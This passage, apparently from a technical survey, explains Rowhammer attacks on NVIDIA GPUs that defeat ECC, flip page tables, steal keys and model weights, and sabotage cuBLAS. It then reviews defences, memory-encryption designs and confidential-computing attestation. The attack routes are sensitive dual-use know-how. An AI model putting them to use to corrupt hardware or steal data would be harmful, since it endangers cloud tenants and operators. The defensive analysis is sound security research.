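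GPUBreach, the attack that bypassed the IOMMU through the driver's data, could also do a lot of damage without leaving the GPU. Lin and colleagues used it to steal secret keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC encryption library and copy a language model's weights. They also changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, the library that performs much of the arithmetic in neural networks, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the model's weights would not detect this change, because it is in the code.

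All three attacks still needed ECC to be off.

### How GPUThor overwhelmed ECC

ECC fails when two or more flips land in the same word, and this becomes much more likely as the number of flips grows. One gigabyte contains 2³⁰ ÷ 16 ≈ 67 million words of 128 data bits. If *N* flips fall at random on *W* words, the expected number of double flips is about

*N*² ÷ 2*W*.

By this estimate, GPUHammer's 16 flips per gigabyte would produce one double flip in about 500,000 GB. GDDRHammer's 758 would produce one in about 230 GB, or roughly a 20% chance of finding one on a 48 GB card. GPUThor produced about 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte, close to the 550,000 that the strongest attacks on ordinary main memory have reached.

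The team hammered four banks on each of four cards with ECC off and counted the flips in each 16-byte block. The formula predicts the results surprisingly well:

| GPU | Flips per GB | Double flips predicted | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 49 | 53 | 0 |

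The predictions cover the same four banks, which hold 0.5 GB on the A6000 and 0.25 GB on the others. The actual numbers are all slightly higher than predicted, so bit flips probably cluster a little.

Lin and colleagues then turned ECC on, but only for the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards did not offer the option. Hammering four banks caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error, in which ECC miscorrected three flipped bits by flipping a fourth.

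The simplest use of this is to stop other people's work. An uncorrectable error ends every program on the card and makes it unusable until someone resets it. The team caused about one error per hour. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, a figure from earlier research on cloud machines, the card is out of service for

0.3 h ÷ (1.02 h + 0.3 h) ≈ 23% of the time.

The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a lower rate of one error every two hours, based on a single bank.

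NVIDIA's cards also replace a damaged row with one of eight spares in the same bank after an uncorrectable error. The A6000 used up the spares in one bank within 18 hours and marked itself as defective. A dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

Gaining control of the host is harder with ECC on, but the team managed it in two ways. The first used a double flip in a page table. The GPU detects the error but lets programs run for about ten more milliseconds, during which the attacker's GPU kernel can use the corrupted entry. This was enough to gain administrator rights if the IOMMU was off. The second used the triple flip, which the GPU treated as a corrected error, so the attacker's program kept running and had time to get around the IOMMU as well.

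Defeating both protections depended on that one triple flip. If flips fell at random, an A6000 would have only about three triple flips in its 48 GB. With ECC on, the team needed about a day to search each of the card's 384 banks for uncorrectable errors, so an attacker with another A6000 might have to search for months. The search could be shorter if flips cluster, and the A5000 had two triple flips where the same calculation predicts 0.5. Double flips are far more common, and 26 of the 94 were in positions the attack could use.

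| Attack | GPU | ECC | IOMMU | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | RTX A6000 | Off | No role in the attack | Model accuracy reduced to 0.1% or less |
| GDDRHammer, 2026 | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GeForge, 2026 | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Control of the host; keys and model weights stolen |
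| GPUThor, 2026 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off | On | Higher privileges in 0.6 to 1.2 minutes |
| GPUThor, 2026 | RTX A6000 | On | No role in the attack | About one crash per hour |
| GPUThor, double flip | RTX A6000 | On | Off | Control of the host after four days of preparation |
| GPUThor, triple flip | RTX A6000 | On | On | Control of the host after four days of preparation |

ECC is still worth having because it slows the attack. With ECC off, the whole attack on the A6000 took 1.1 minutes (compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method). With ECC on, the preparation alone took about four days, which gives an operator time to notice.

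The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the attack gains control of the host on all four cards with ECC on, but the team showed this only on the A6000. The article also reports that the team planned to release its code on November 15, 2026, so operators should assume attackers now have it.

### Which GPUs are at risk

GPUThor found no bit flips on the other GPUs it tested: the A30 (HBM2), the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X), and several GDDR6 cards, including the L4, the L40 and the workstation cards of NVIDIA's Ada generation, which followed Ampere. GPUHammer had also found none on an A100 (HBM2e).

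The GPUThor paper's appendix lists two Ampere GPUs with GDDR6 on which the attack failed, the A10 and a laptop version of the RTX 3080, although the paper says it worked on every such GPU tested. A GPU's generation and memory type are therefore not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. The memory chips on these two GPUs may come from a different manufacturer or use a different form of target row refresh (TRR).

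These results don't prove that the other cards are safe, because the team prepared only one gigabyte of memory on each and used patterns designed for the four vulnerable cards. Earlier researchers caused flips in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, not many more than the A6000's weakest cells need, but they controlled the chips directly with test equipment. It is still unclear whether a program on a GPU can get past the chips' defences.

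Newer HBM3 and GDDR7 memory chips also contain their own ECC, which corrects single-bit flips before the GPU reads the data. This makes it harder for an attacker to find weak cells, but researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5, the main memory of recent servers.

The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggers it, so one tenant can no longer crash all the others this way. This confinement would not help against a triple flip that ECC miscorrects. The GPUThor team warns that such a flip would still let an attacker take over these GPUs, but nobody has yet produced one on them.

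AMD has not reported any flips on its own cards. It says in its security bulletin *GPUHammer* (December 2025) that ECC on its GDDR6 products will correct or report corrupted data. The bulletin predates GPUThor, which showed that ECC can miscorrect data without reporting an error. If AMD's cards use a similar code, AMD's claim does not always hold for triple flips.

### Refresh management and row counters

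TRR on the vulnerable cards refreshes threatened rows about once per 3,000 activations. Refresh management (RFM) lets the memory chip do this more often. The memory controller counts row activations in each bank. When the count reaches a limit, the controller pauses traffic to that bank to give the chip time to refresh threatened rows. With a limit of 64, for example, the chip could refresh them nearly 50 times as often.

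RFM slows down programs that activate many rows. The chip must still select the right rows to refresh, so an attacker might use decoys to make it refresh the wrong ones, as with TRR.

RFM's pauses can also create a side channel, because they depend on programs' memory accesses. If one tenant's accesses trigger a pause, another tenant can measure the delay in its own loads from the same bank. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues used RFM to attack GPUs in *Not so refreshing* (2025), which Lin and colleagues list among the side-channel and covert-channel attacks. Pauses at fixed times would remove this signal, but they would slow down every program, including those that rarely use memory.

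Some GPUs with GDDR6X already use RFM, which may be one reason GPUThor failed on the RTX 4090. In that case, RFM could leak information about a tenant's activity even as it protects the tenant's data from corruption.

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) is more precise than tracking a short list of rows, because every row has its own counter. The chip increments this counter each time it activates the row. When a counter reaches its limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which pauses traffic so that the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows. Activating decoy rows doesn't help an attacker, because the chip counts every row's activations.

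The limit has to be well below the number of activations that can flip a bit. On the A6000, that would mean less than half of 12,300, because an attacker can hammer a victim row from both sides. Smaller memory cells tend to flip after fewer activations, which requires lower limits and therefore more pauses. In main memory, the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 to 10,000 in DDR4, and to 4,800 in the LPDDR4 used in phones.

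PRAC is part of the DDR5 specification. It needs space for the counters and time to update them at every activation, and its pauses could leak information, as RFM's do. GPUThor recommends both RFM and PRAC, but says the overhead of such hardware defences on GPUs is still unexplored. Owners can't add either to an existing card, because both require support in the memory chips and the controller.

### Stronger codes and integrity checks

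A stronger code could correct two flips per word and detect three. For 128 data bits, a standard design of this kind needs 17 check bits instead of 8. On a 48 GB card, the check bits would take up about 6.4 GB instead of 3 GB and require more memory traffic.

This would stop GPUThor in its current form. Only words with at least four flips could still cause a silent error, and at the A5000's flip rate, random flips would produce an average of about 0.07 such words on the whole 24 GB card. But that number grows with the fourth power of the flip rate, so if attackers found a way to double the rate, they would produce 16 times as many.

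Servers often use a different kind of error-correcting code, chipkill, for their main memory. It can repair all the data from one failed chip, so it can also repair several bit flips in the same chip. Chipkill spreads each word over many chips, which doesn't suit cards like the A6000, where each memory controller is connected to a single chip. With chipkill, a GPU would have to read several chips for every access, which would use more bandwidth.

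An integrity check only has to detect that data has changed, so it can handle any number of bit flips. The strongest version uses a secret key to calculate a checksum for each block of memory. Protecting only the page tables this way would require far less computation and storage than protecting all memory. It would block the route that all the 2026 attacks used to gain control of the host, but an attacker could still damage model weights.

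Software can check weights without new hardware by computing a checksum when it loads a model and recomputing it periodically. This detects a bit flip only after it has happened, and each check has to read the whole model. Reading a 14 GB model at 2 TB per second takes at least 7 milliseconds, which is negligible once a minute but would add a noticeable delay if repeated for every token.

### Keeping data away from weak cells

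An attacker needs to place valuable data on a cell that they know will flip. GPUHammer could do this partly because NVIDIA's driver gives a large allocation the same physical layout every time. If the driver randomised the layout for each run, the attacker would have to work it out again. The driver could also delay reusing freed memory, so that an attacker can't predict who will receive it next.

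Scattering an allocation over many small areas makes TLBs less effective, and holding memory back leaves less for programs. Randomisation was more effective when finding a useful flip took 20 hours. GPUThor can find one in less than a minute with ECC off, so an attacker can search again in each run. Randomisation should help more with ECC on, because the attacker then has to predict exactly where a corrupted page-table entry will point.

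A more dependable option is to keep different kinds of data physically apart. Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver first places page tables in an area far from users' data. When this area is full, the driver places more page tables in memory that users' programs also use, which makes the attack possible. NVIDIA could reserve a larger area, with unused rows around it to absorb the disturbance.

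This would not take much memory. With 4 KB pages and 8 bytes per entry, the lowest level of page tables for a whole 48 GB card would take up

48 GB ÷ 4 KB × 8 bytes ≈ 100 MB,

or about 0.2% of the card. A program can map the same memory many times, so the driver would also have to limit how many page tables each process can create. No NVIDIA driver is known to do this. The driver would need to know which rows are physically next to each other, and the GPUHammer team found that on the A6000 these are not always the rows with consecutive numbers.

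MIG's separate memory channels already keep tenants' data apart in a similar way. According to GPUHammer, this prevents one tenant from flipping bits in another's data, because their data never shares a bank. GPUHammer did not test whether a tenant could corrupt its own page tables to escape its instance.

### Watching the error counts

ECC can reveal an attack because the GPU counts corrected errors, uncorrectable errors and replaced rows, and an administrator can read these counts with nvidia-smi. A healthy card should have few errors, whereas GPUThor found more than 14,000 weak bits per bank on the A6000. Weak cells differ from one card to the next, so an attacker has to search the card they want to attack. They can avoid uncorrectable errors during this search, but only by causing many corrected ones.

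The counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising, so an operator should respond to the first sudden increase. A triple bit flip can also appear as an ordinary corrected error, and it doesn't trigger a row replacement.

Attackers can use the ECC error counts too, because any user can read them and learn when a bit has flipped. Hiding the counts would not be enough, because an attacker can also detect a flip by timing a GPU kernel. In the GPUThor tests, a kernel took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when ECC corrected an error.

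### NVIDIA's current advice

NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026, which OSG (2026), a US research-computing network, summarises for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence, and a driver update alone does not fix the problem. It also advises owners to turn on the IOMMU and check that it works, monitor errors and unexpected resets, and review how they share GPUs. It recommends its data-centre products for systems that need more protection.

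According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU "can block or substantially limit" the route to control of the host. "Limit" is more accurate, because the IOMMU stopped the double-flip attack but GPUBreach and the triple-flip attack bypassed it. The IOMMU also does not protect other tenants' data on the GPU.

The GPUThor team advises against sharing these cards between customers, The Hacker News reports. Passing the whole card through to one virtual machine is safer, because a tenant who corrupts the page tables there gains little control they don't already have. A card with a single user can still be at risk if that user runs untrusted programs, since an ordinary program could use the GPU to gain administrator rights on the machine.

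## Encrypting and authenticating GPU memory

An attacker with physical access to the server is less constrained than a Rowhammer attacker, who can flip only certain bits and only through programs running on the GPU. On a card with GDDR memory, they can attach probes to the connections between the GPU and its memory chips, read the data that passes and replace it with their own. Page tables, MIG and the IOMMU don't prevent this, because the probes bypass them.

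Research on protecting GPU memory usually treats the GPU chip as the security boundary. Data in registers and caches stays unencrypted, and everything that leaves the chip needs protection. *Adaptive Security Support for Heterogeneous Memory on GPUs* (Yuan, Awad and colleagues) distinguishes three goals. Encryption provides confidentiality, so an attacker can't read the data. Message authentication codes (MACs) provide integrity, so an attacker can't change the data unnoticed. Integrity trees provide freshness, which prevents an attacker from restoring an older version of the data.

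### One cache line out to memory and back

Counter-mode encryption uses a cipher, normally AES, to produce a string of random-looking bits called a pad, and combines the pad with the data:

pad = *E*_*K*(address, counter)

*C* = *P* ⊕ pad, and *P* = *C* ⊕ pad.

*P* is the data, *C* is the encrypted data and *K* is a secret key that stays on the chip. If the counter is already on the chip, the memory controller can compute the pad while it fetches the data from memory. Decryption then adds only one clock cycle.

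A pad must never encrypt two different pieces of data. Suppose the pad 1011 encrypts 0110 as 1101 and later encrypts 0011 as 1000. XORing the two encrypted values gives 0101, the same result as XORing the two original values. The pad cancels out, so an attacker who knows one original value can calculate the other. The address makes pads differ between locations, and the counter makes them differ over time.

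A MAC is a short checksum that only someone with the key can calculate:

MAC = *H*_*K*′(*C*, address, counter).

Suppose the L2 cache has to write a changed 128-byte line back to memory, and the line's counter is 5. The memory controller takes four steps:

1. It raises the counter to 6.
2. It generates eight pads, because AES produces only 16 bytes at a time, and encrypts the line with them.
3. It calculates an 8-byte MAC from the encrypted line, the address and the new counter.
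4. It writes the encrypted line and the MAC to memory and updates the tree that protects the counter.

When a program needs the line again, the controller fetches it with its MAC and, if necessary, its counter. It checks the counter against the tree, recalculates the MAC and decrypts the line. To save time, most designs give the data to the program before the checks finish and raise an exception if one fails.

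The MAC is necessary because flipping a bit of *C* flips the same bit of *P*. An attacker could therefore flip the top exponent bit of a model weight without knowing the key. With a MAC, the controller detects the change. It also detects when an attacker copies a valid line and its MAC from another address, because the address no longer matches.

But an attacker could record the line, its MAC and the counter 5, and put all three back later. The MAC would still match, because the three were once valid together. The integrity tree is meant to stop this, which is called a replay attack. The controller calculates a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each block of counters. It then combines 16 hashes into a node, hashes the node, and repeats this until one hash is left, the root, which never leaves the chip. An attacker can restore an old counter and all the old hashes above it in memory, but can't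 change the root.

The controller rarely has to climb the whole tree because it can stop at the first node that is already in an on-chip cache. Early designs built the tree over all of memory, but the newer Bonsai Merkle tree covers only the counters. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) explains that this is enough because the MAC depends on the counter, so old data fails the check if the counter is current. The tree also protects confidentiality, since an attacker who could reset a counter could make the controller reuse a pad.

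### Why this is hard on a GPU

With an 8-byte MAC for every 128-byte line, an 80 GB GPU needs

80 GB ÷ 128 bytes × 8 bytes = 5 GB

for MACs alone, or 6.25% of its memory.

Counters can take up even more space. Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment for CPUs, keeps a 56-bit counter for every 64 bytes of data, which adds 11% according to *MGX* (2020). Split counters are much smaller. *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs*, by Yuan, Yudha and colleagues, simulates a version in which 128 lines share one 128-bit counter and each line has its own 7-bit counter. Together, these take up 128 bytes per 16 KB of data. When a 7-bit counter overflows, however, the GPU has to re-encrypt all the lines that share the large one.

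At this rate, the counters for 80 GB take up about 0.6 GB and the tree about 0.04 GB. With the MACs, the total is roughly 5.7 GB.

The extra memory traffic is a bigger problem than slower loads. A GPU can run other warps while it waits for a load, but many GPU programs already use most of the available bandwidth. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) found that the encryption hardware was also too slow. With one AES engine in each memory controller, a GPU could encrypt only 48 GB per second in total, far less than GDDR memory can deliver.

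Yuan, Yudha and colleagues solved this part with AES engines that produce 16 bytes per clock cycle. At 850 MHz, two such engines in each of 32 memory controllers can encrypt

16 bytes × 850 MHz × 2 × 32 ≈ 870 GB/s,

which matches the simulated GPU's memory. Even so, programs lost 65.9% of their speed on average, so they took almost three times as long. A fluid simulation lost 91%. Making encryption and MAC calculations instantaneous didn't help, but giving the GPU unlimited on-chip caches for MACs, counters and tree nodes removed most of the loss. Fetching MACs accounted for 26% of all memory requests, and fetching counters for another 22%.

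### Designs that use GPU access patterns

A program typically copies its input to the GPU once and then only reads it, or updates a whole array at a time, so neighbouring lines often have the same counter value. *Common Counters* (Na, Lee and colleagues) uses this to avoid fetching most counters. It divides memory into 128 KB segments and keeps up to 15 common counter values on the chip. A table records which value, if any, applies to each segment. For 80 GB of memory, this table takes only 320 KB, so a small cache can hold the parts in use.

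When a program writes to a segment, the GPU goes back to the ordinary counters for that segment. After each GPU kernel or data transfer, it scans the counters that may have changed and updates the table. Scanning took less than 0.4% of the running time. Each program also gets a new encryption key, because its counters restart from zero and reusing a key would repeat old pads.

Na and colleagues report an average performance loss of 2.9%, assuming that the MACs are stored in a separate memory chip for error-correcting codes and arrive with the data. With MACs in ordinary memory, the loss was 13.9%. The second figure is more realistic because GDDR cards have no such chip.

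Yuan, Awad and colleagues measured a loss of 49.4% when they simulated Common Counters. They tested only programs that use memory heavily, whereas Na and colleagues included many that don't. Yuan's group also modelled a problem caused by dividing GPU memory into partitions, each with its own controller. A GPU spreads neighbouring lines over many partitions to use all the controllers at once. Lines that share a block of counters can then be in 32 different partitions, and each partition has to fetch its own copy of the block.

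Yuan, Solihin and Zhou (2021), in *PSSM*, remove this duplication by grouping counters according to each line's position within its partition. Each partition has its own counters and its own tree. Lines in different partitions can have the same local address, so the pad also depends on the partition's number:

*C* = *E*_*K*(local address, counter, partition, sector) ⊕ *P*.

PSSM encrypts each 32-byte sector (a quarter of a line) separately but stores one MAC for the whole line. This reduced the average performance loss from 59% to 19% with 8-byte MACs and to 17% with 4-byte MACs. With encryption alone, the loss fell from 30% to 5%, so most of the remaining loss comes from the integrity checks.

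A random change has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing a 4-byte MAC check. PSSM considers this safe because the GPU would restart after the first failure. However, the paper on the adaptive design, which all three PSSM researchers also worked on, recommends at least 50 bits for a GPU with 4 GB of memory. Eight bytes seem the better choice for a data-centre GPU, which has far more memory to protect.

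The adaptive design builds on PSSM and varies its protection by type of data. Data that a GPU kernel only reads, such as model weights, doesn't change while the kernel runs, so an attacker has no older version to restore. All read-only regions can therefore share one on-chip counter and need no integrity tree. The counter must change when the host loads new data into a region and marks it as read-only again. Otherwise, an attacker could restore the previous kernel's input.

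The design uses one MAC per 4 KB, instead of one per line, for data that a program reads or writes from start to finish. Checking this MAC requires the whole 4 KB, so the design keeps one MAC per line for data that programs access at random. Small detectors predict the kind of access and were right 83% of the time. A wrong prediction causes extra traffic but doesn't weaken the protection.

MACs, counters and tree nodes added 189% to memory traffic in the unoptimised design but only 6% in the adaptive one. The adaptive design reduced performance by 8.09% on average, and by considerably more for programs with many random writes. It does not save memory, because it reserves space for both kinds of MAC and for all the counters.

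*Plutus*, by Abdullah, Zhou and Awad, avoids fetching many MACs. It encrypts data with AES-XTS, so changing any bit of an encrypted 16-byte block makes the whole block decrypt to random-looking data. GPU programs often reuse values, so the controller stores 256 recent ones. If enough of a decrypted block matches these values, an attacker almost certainly hasn't changed it, and the controller doesn't need to fetch its MAC.

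A block holds four 32-bit values, and Plutus compares the upper 28 bits of each. The chance that a random value matches one of the 256 is

256 ÷ 2²⁸ = 2⁻²⁰.

Plutus skips the MAC only if at least three of the four values match. For a block that an attacker has changed, the chance of this is about

4 × (2⁻²⁰)³ = 2⁻⁵⁸,

which is lower than the 2⁻⁵⁶ chance of guessing one of SGX's 56-bit MACs. If fewer values match, the controller fetches the MAC as usual. The tree still detects replays. The shortcut does create a possible side channel, because the timing of a load can reveal whether it returned common values.

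The Plutus paper reports an average speedup of 16.86% over PSSM in its results but 11.65% in its conclusion. Neither figure measures how much slower Plutus is than an unprotected GPU. The PSSM version in this comparison stores an 8-byte MAC for every 32 bytes of data, which requires extra storage equal to a quarter of the protected memory. In PSSM's own tests, that version slowed the GPU by 42%. If the same loss applied here, Plutus would still slow the GPU by about a third, though the two papers tested different programs.

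| Design | What it reduces | Speed lost in its own tests | Speed lost in Yuan, Awad and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU design without changes | – | – | 53.9% |
| Common Counters | Counter traffic | 13.9%, or 2.9% with MACs in an ECC chip | 49.4% |
| PSSM | Duplicate counters and tree nodes | 19% with 8-byte MACs, 17% with 4-byte MACs | 18.6% |
| Adaptive design | Traffic for read-only and sequential data | 8.09% | 8.09% |
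| Plutus | MAC, counter and tree traffic | Not stated | Not tested |

The last column gives the fairest comparison because every design ran the same 15 memory-intensive programs on the same simulated GPU. A 53.9% loss means a program takes more than twice as long, while an 8.09% loss means it takes 9% longer.

Nobody has built any of these designs into a GPU, and the speed tests did not include large language models. Text generation with these models should suit the adaptive design well, since the GPU reads large amounts of unchanging weights in order.

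### Encryption that reveals repeated values

Direct encryption, a simpler option, puts the data itself through the cipher and needs no counters. Decryption can't begin until the data arrives, but Yuan, Yudha and colleagues found that GPUs tolerate this delay well. Direct encryption was faster than counter mode even when each operation took 160 cycles.

AES-XTS normally includes the address in the calculation, so the same value looks different in different places. Without a counter, however, the encryption is deterministic, which means that the same value at the same address always looks the same:

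*C* = *E*_*K*(address, *P*).

Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address and writes yes, no, no, yes. Someone recording the memory traffic might see the encrypted values 7F, 2A, 2A, 7F, shortened here to one byte each. They can't decrypt these values, but they can tell that the first and last answers are the same and that the middle two are the opposite answer. If they learn one of the answers some other way, they know all four.

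An attacker who can choose some of the inputs could build a dictionary of their encrypted forms. For example, a customer of a language-model service could send known words, record the encrypted memory for each, and then look for the same patterns while the service handles other customers' prompts. This hypothetical attack would work only if the service kept the same key, reused the same addresses, and handled data that left the GPU's caches.

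Including a counter in the encryption, as Plutus does, hides repeated values. But the counters take up too much space to keep on the chip, and once they are in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore old ones and make the repeated values visible again. Hiding them reliably requires an integrity tree or some other protection for the counters, which adds memory traffic. Designers who leave out replay protection to save bandwidth often leave out the counters too, which makes the encryption deterministic. The 2025 attack TEE.fail exploited deterministic encryption in servers' main memory.

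### What NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt

In confidential computing mode, NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs protect their HBM with access control rather than encryption, according to Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) in *Confidential LLM Inference*. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPU confines its compute engines to a protected region of memory in this mode. A copy engine decrypts data entering the region from unprotected memory and checks its integrity. The data stays unencrypted inside the region, and the copy engine encrypts it when it leaves.

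Wang and Oswald list "memory encryption" among Hopper's features. They may mean these encrypted transfers, since Chrapek and colleagues give a more specific account that matches how the copy engines work.

HBM may need encryption even though it is inside the GPU's package. Yuan, Awad and colleagues consider it out of an attacker's reach there, unlike GDDR chips. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a dishonest data-centre employee with ordinary tools, but less so if it is a well-equipped laboratory that can open the package. The PSSM team adds that Rowhammer might change data in HBM without anyone opening the package. Abdullah and colleagues also argue for encryption because GPU makers often buy memory from other companies and would otherwise have to trust those companies' chips.

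Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 adds HBM encryption, but they didn't test it because no cloud provider offered the B100 with confidential computing at the time. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They write that data stays encrypted and integrity-protected in GPU memory, but their list of what the system encrypts includes only the command channel, NVLink, and transfers to and from the CPU. They measured speed and did not check the security claims.

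Their measurements do rule out some possibilities. Confidential computing reserved a fixed 700 MB on the B200 and left the usable 183 GB unchanged. An 8-byte MAC for every 128 bytes would need

183 GB × 6.25% ≈ 11.4 GB,

so the B200 can't be storing such MACs in ordinary memory, though it could keep shorter ones among its ECC bits. Split counters for the whole memory would need about 1.4 GB, which is also too much.

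Computation on the GPU ran almost as fast with confidential computing on as with it off. This is consistent with unencrypted HBM, but also with direct encryption by fast enough engines. If Blackwell encrypts its HBM, the encryption is therefore probably deterministic, and someone who could probe the memory could see when values repeat. Customers who need protection against physical attacks should ask NVIDIA exactly what Blackwell encrypts and whether it detects replayed data.

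## Confidential computing on GPUs

Encrypting memory keeps out an attacker who taps the memory chips, but a server's operator can still reach the data through the driver. Confidential computing moves the driver into a virtual machine that the host cannot read, and the GPU blocks the host's access to GPU memory. The tenant can verify both remotely before sending any data. Confidential computing does not protect availability, so the operator can still switch the machine off.

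### Early designs

Graviton (2018) proposed changing the GPU's command processor, which reads commands from the queues, so that a tenant could submit work and copy data without trusting the host's driver. The design could be tested only in emulation because NVIDIA's GPUs are closed. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, HIX offers no protection against someone who taps that connection or the GPU's memory. Telekine (2020) separated the tenant's program from the GPU through API remoting, in which a program sends its GPU calls elsewhere to run.

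Later designs avoided new hardware. SAGE (2023) used a protected program on the CPU to check the code on the GPU, and Honeycomb (2023) analysed GPU programs before loading them. NVIDIA, which could build protections into its own chips, introduced the first commercial system with its Hopper GPUs in 2023.

### Starting and checking the GPU

NVIDIA's system needs a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines (VMs), through either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts each confidential VM's memory with a separate key that the host never receives. The host passes a GPU through to the VM, and the VM runs the GPU's driver.

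NVIDIA has published little about what happens next. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs it on an H100 by observing the open parts of the driver and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

The GPU starts with a secure boot. A small security processor first checks its own firmware. It then receives the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP) from the driver and checks NVIDIA's signature before letting the GSP start. SEC2, a processor NVIDIA designed for confidential computing, starts last. An operator can load altered firmware onto the card, but the GPU should block it from running.

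Next, the driver and the GSP agree on a secret through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. They derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the driver.

In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. Researchers tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million register positions from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a nonzero value, compared with only 1,042 positions (about 0.02%) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do, so it is hard to judge whether they reveal anything useful.

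The tenant can now ask for attestation, a signed hardware report that shows what hardware and software is running. Each GPU contains a unique secret that NVIDIA burned into it at the factory. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs the report. The report has room for 64 measurements, which are hashes of firmware and settings. A verifier, usually a program in the tenant's virtual machine, makes three checks:

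1. It follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's key to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root, and asks NVIDIA's server whether any certificate has been revoked.
2. It checks the report's signature.
3. It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.

The tenant no longer has to trust the operator but does have to trust NVIDIA, which writes the firmware, issues the certificates and supplies the reference values.

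Sources differ on what attestation enables. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, but in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the driver and the GPU create those keys earlier. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver accepts no work until NVIDIA's attestation software, or the user, sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. A user could therefore set the bit without checking anything.

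A tenant can avoid relying on this bit by uploading the model encrypted and keeping the decryption key on their own server. That server sends the key to the virtual machine only after checking reports from both the CPU and the GPU. If either check fails, the operator has only encrypted data.

### Sending a prompt to the GPU

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the virtual machine cannot write directly to the GPU's protected memory. They exchange data through a staging buffer (NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer), an area of ordinary main memory that the host can also read. For a prompt to a language model, the exchange works as follows:

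1. NVIDIA's library encrypts the prompt inside the virtual machine and writes the result to the staging buffer.
2. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted prompt over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. It checks that nobody has changed the prompt and decrypts it into protected GPU memory.
3. The GPU kernels process the prompt at full speed.
4. A copy engine encrypts the answer with a different key and writes it to the staging buffer, where the virtual machine collects and decrypts it.

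Some of this is inference, because the library is closed and the researchers could only observe which keys and encryption functions it used.

Each encrypted transfer also uses a counter, which exposes replayed messages. As with memory encryption, no counter value may repeat under one key, so the system needs new keys before the values run out. According to NVIDIA's notes, an application crashes if the counter values run out in the eight-GPU mode on Hopper. As of August 2025, neither that mode nor Blackwell GPUs could change keys during operation, so a tenant had to restart the virtual machine to get new ones.

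When a tenant leaves, SEC2 can reset the GPU, delete the session keys and wipe the memory before anyone else can reach it.

### One GPU, eight GPUs and Blackwell

Confidential computing normally gives a tenant whole GPUs, which avoids most of the leaks between MIG instances. NVIDIA's notes list MPS as unsupported in confidential computing mode, and Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MIG was not supported either.

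The first version, on Hopper, allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. For larger models, NVIDIA added Protected PCIe, which assigns eight H100 or H200 GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not between the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *PPCIE Introduction*, encrypting traffic between the GPUs would require the copy engines to process everything twice, once at each end, which could slow programs down. NVIDIA instead decided to trust the NVLink connections.

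This is a reasonable choice against an operator who attacks only through software, because no other tenant uses the switches. It does not stop someone who can tap the connections. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* concedes this but suggests that attackers would have trouble obtaining equipment that can decode NVLink.

Blackwell's data-centre GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's August 2025 software supported only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine, but later drivers allow more. *The Serialized Bridge* describes two tenants using one B300 server at the same time. Each tenant had two GPUs and could not see the other's. Copies between one tenant's GPUs ran at 510 GB per second.

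| System | GPUs per tenant | Traffic with the CPU | Traffic between GPUs | GPU memory | What attestation covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | One | Encrypted | None | Access control only | The GPU |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Eight, with four switches | Encrypted | Plain text | Access control only | GPUs, switches and their layout |
| B200 and B300 | One, two, four or eight | Encrypted | Encrypted | Probably access control only | The GPUs, but not the switches' routing |
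| RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell | One | Encrypted | None | Encrypted | The GPU |

The entries on GPU memory partly resolve the disagreement about Blackwell. NVIDIA's notes mention memory encryption for the RTX Pro 6000, which uses GDDR7, but not for the B200, which uses HBM. *The Serialized Bridge* also describes the B300's HBM as protected by access control, but the source it cites for this covers only Hopper.

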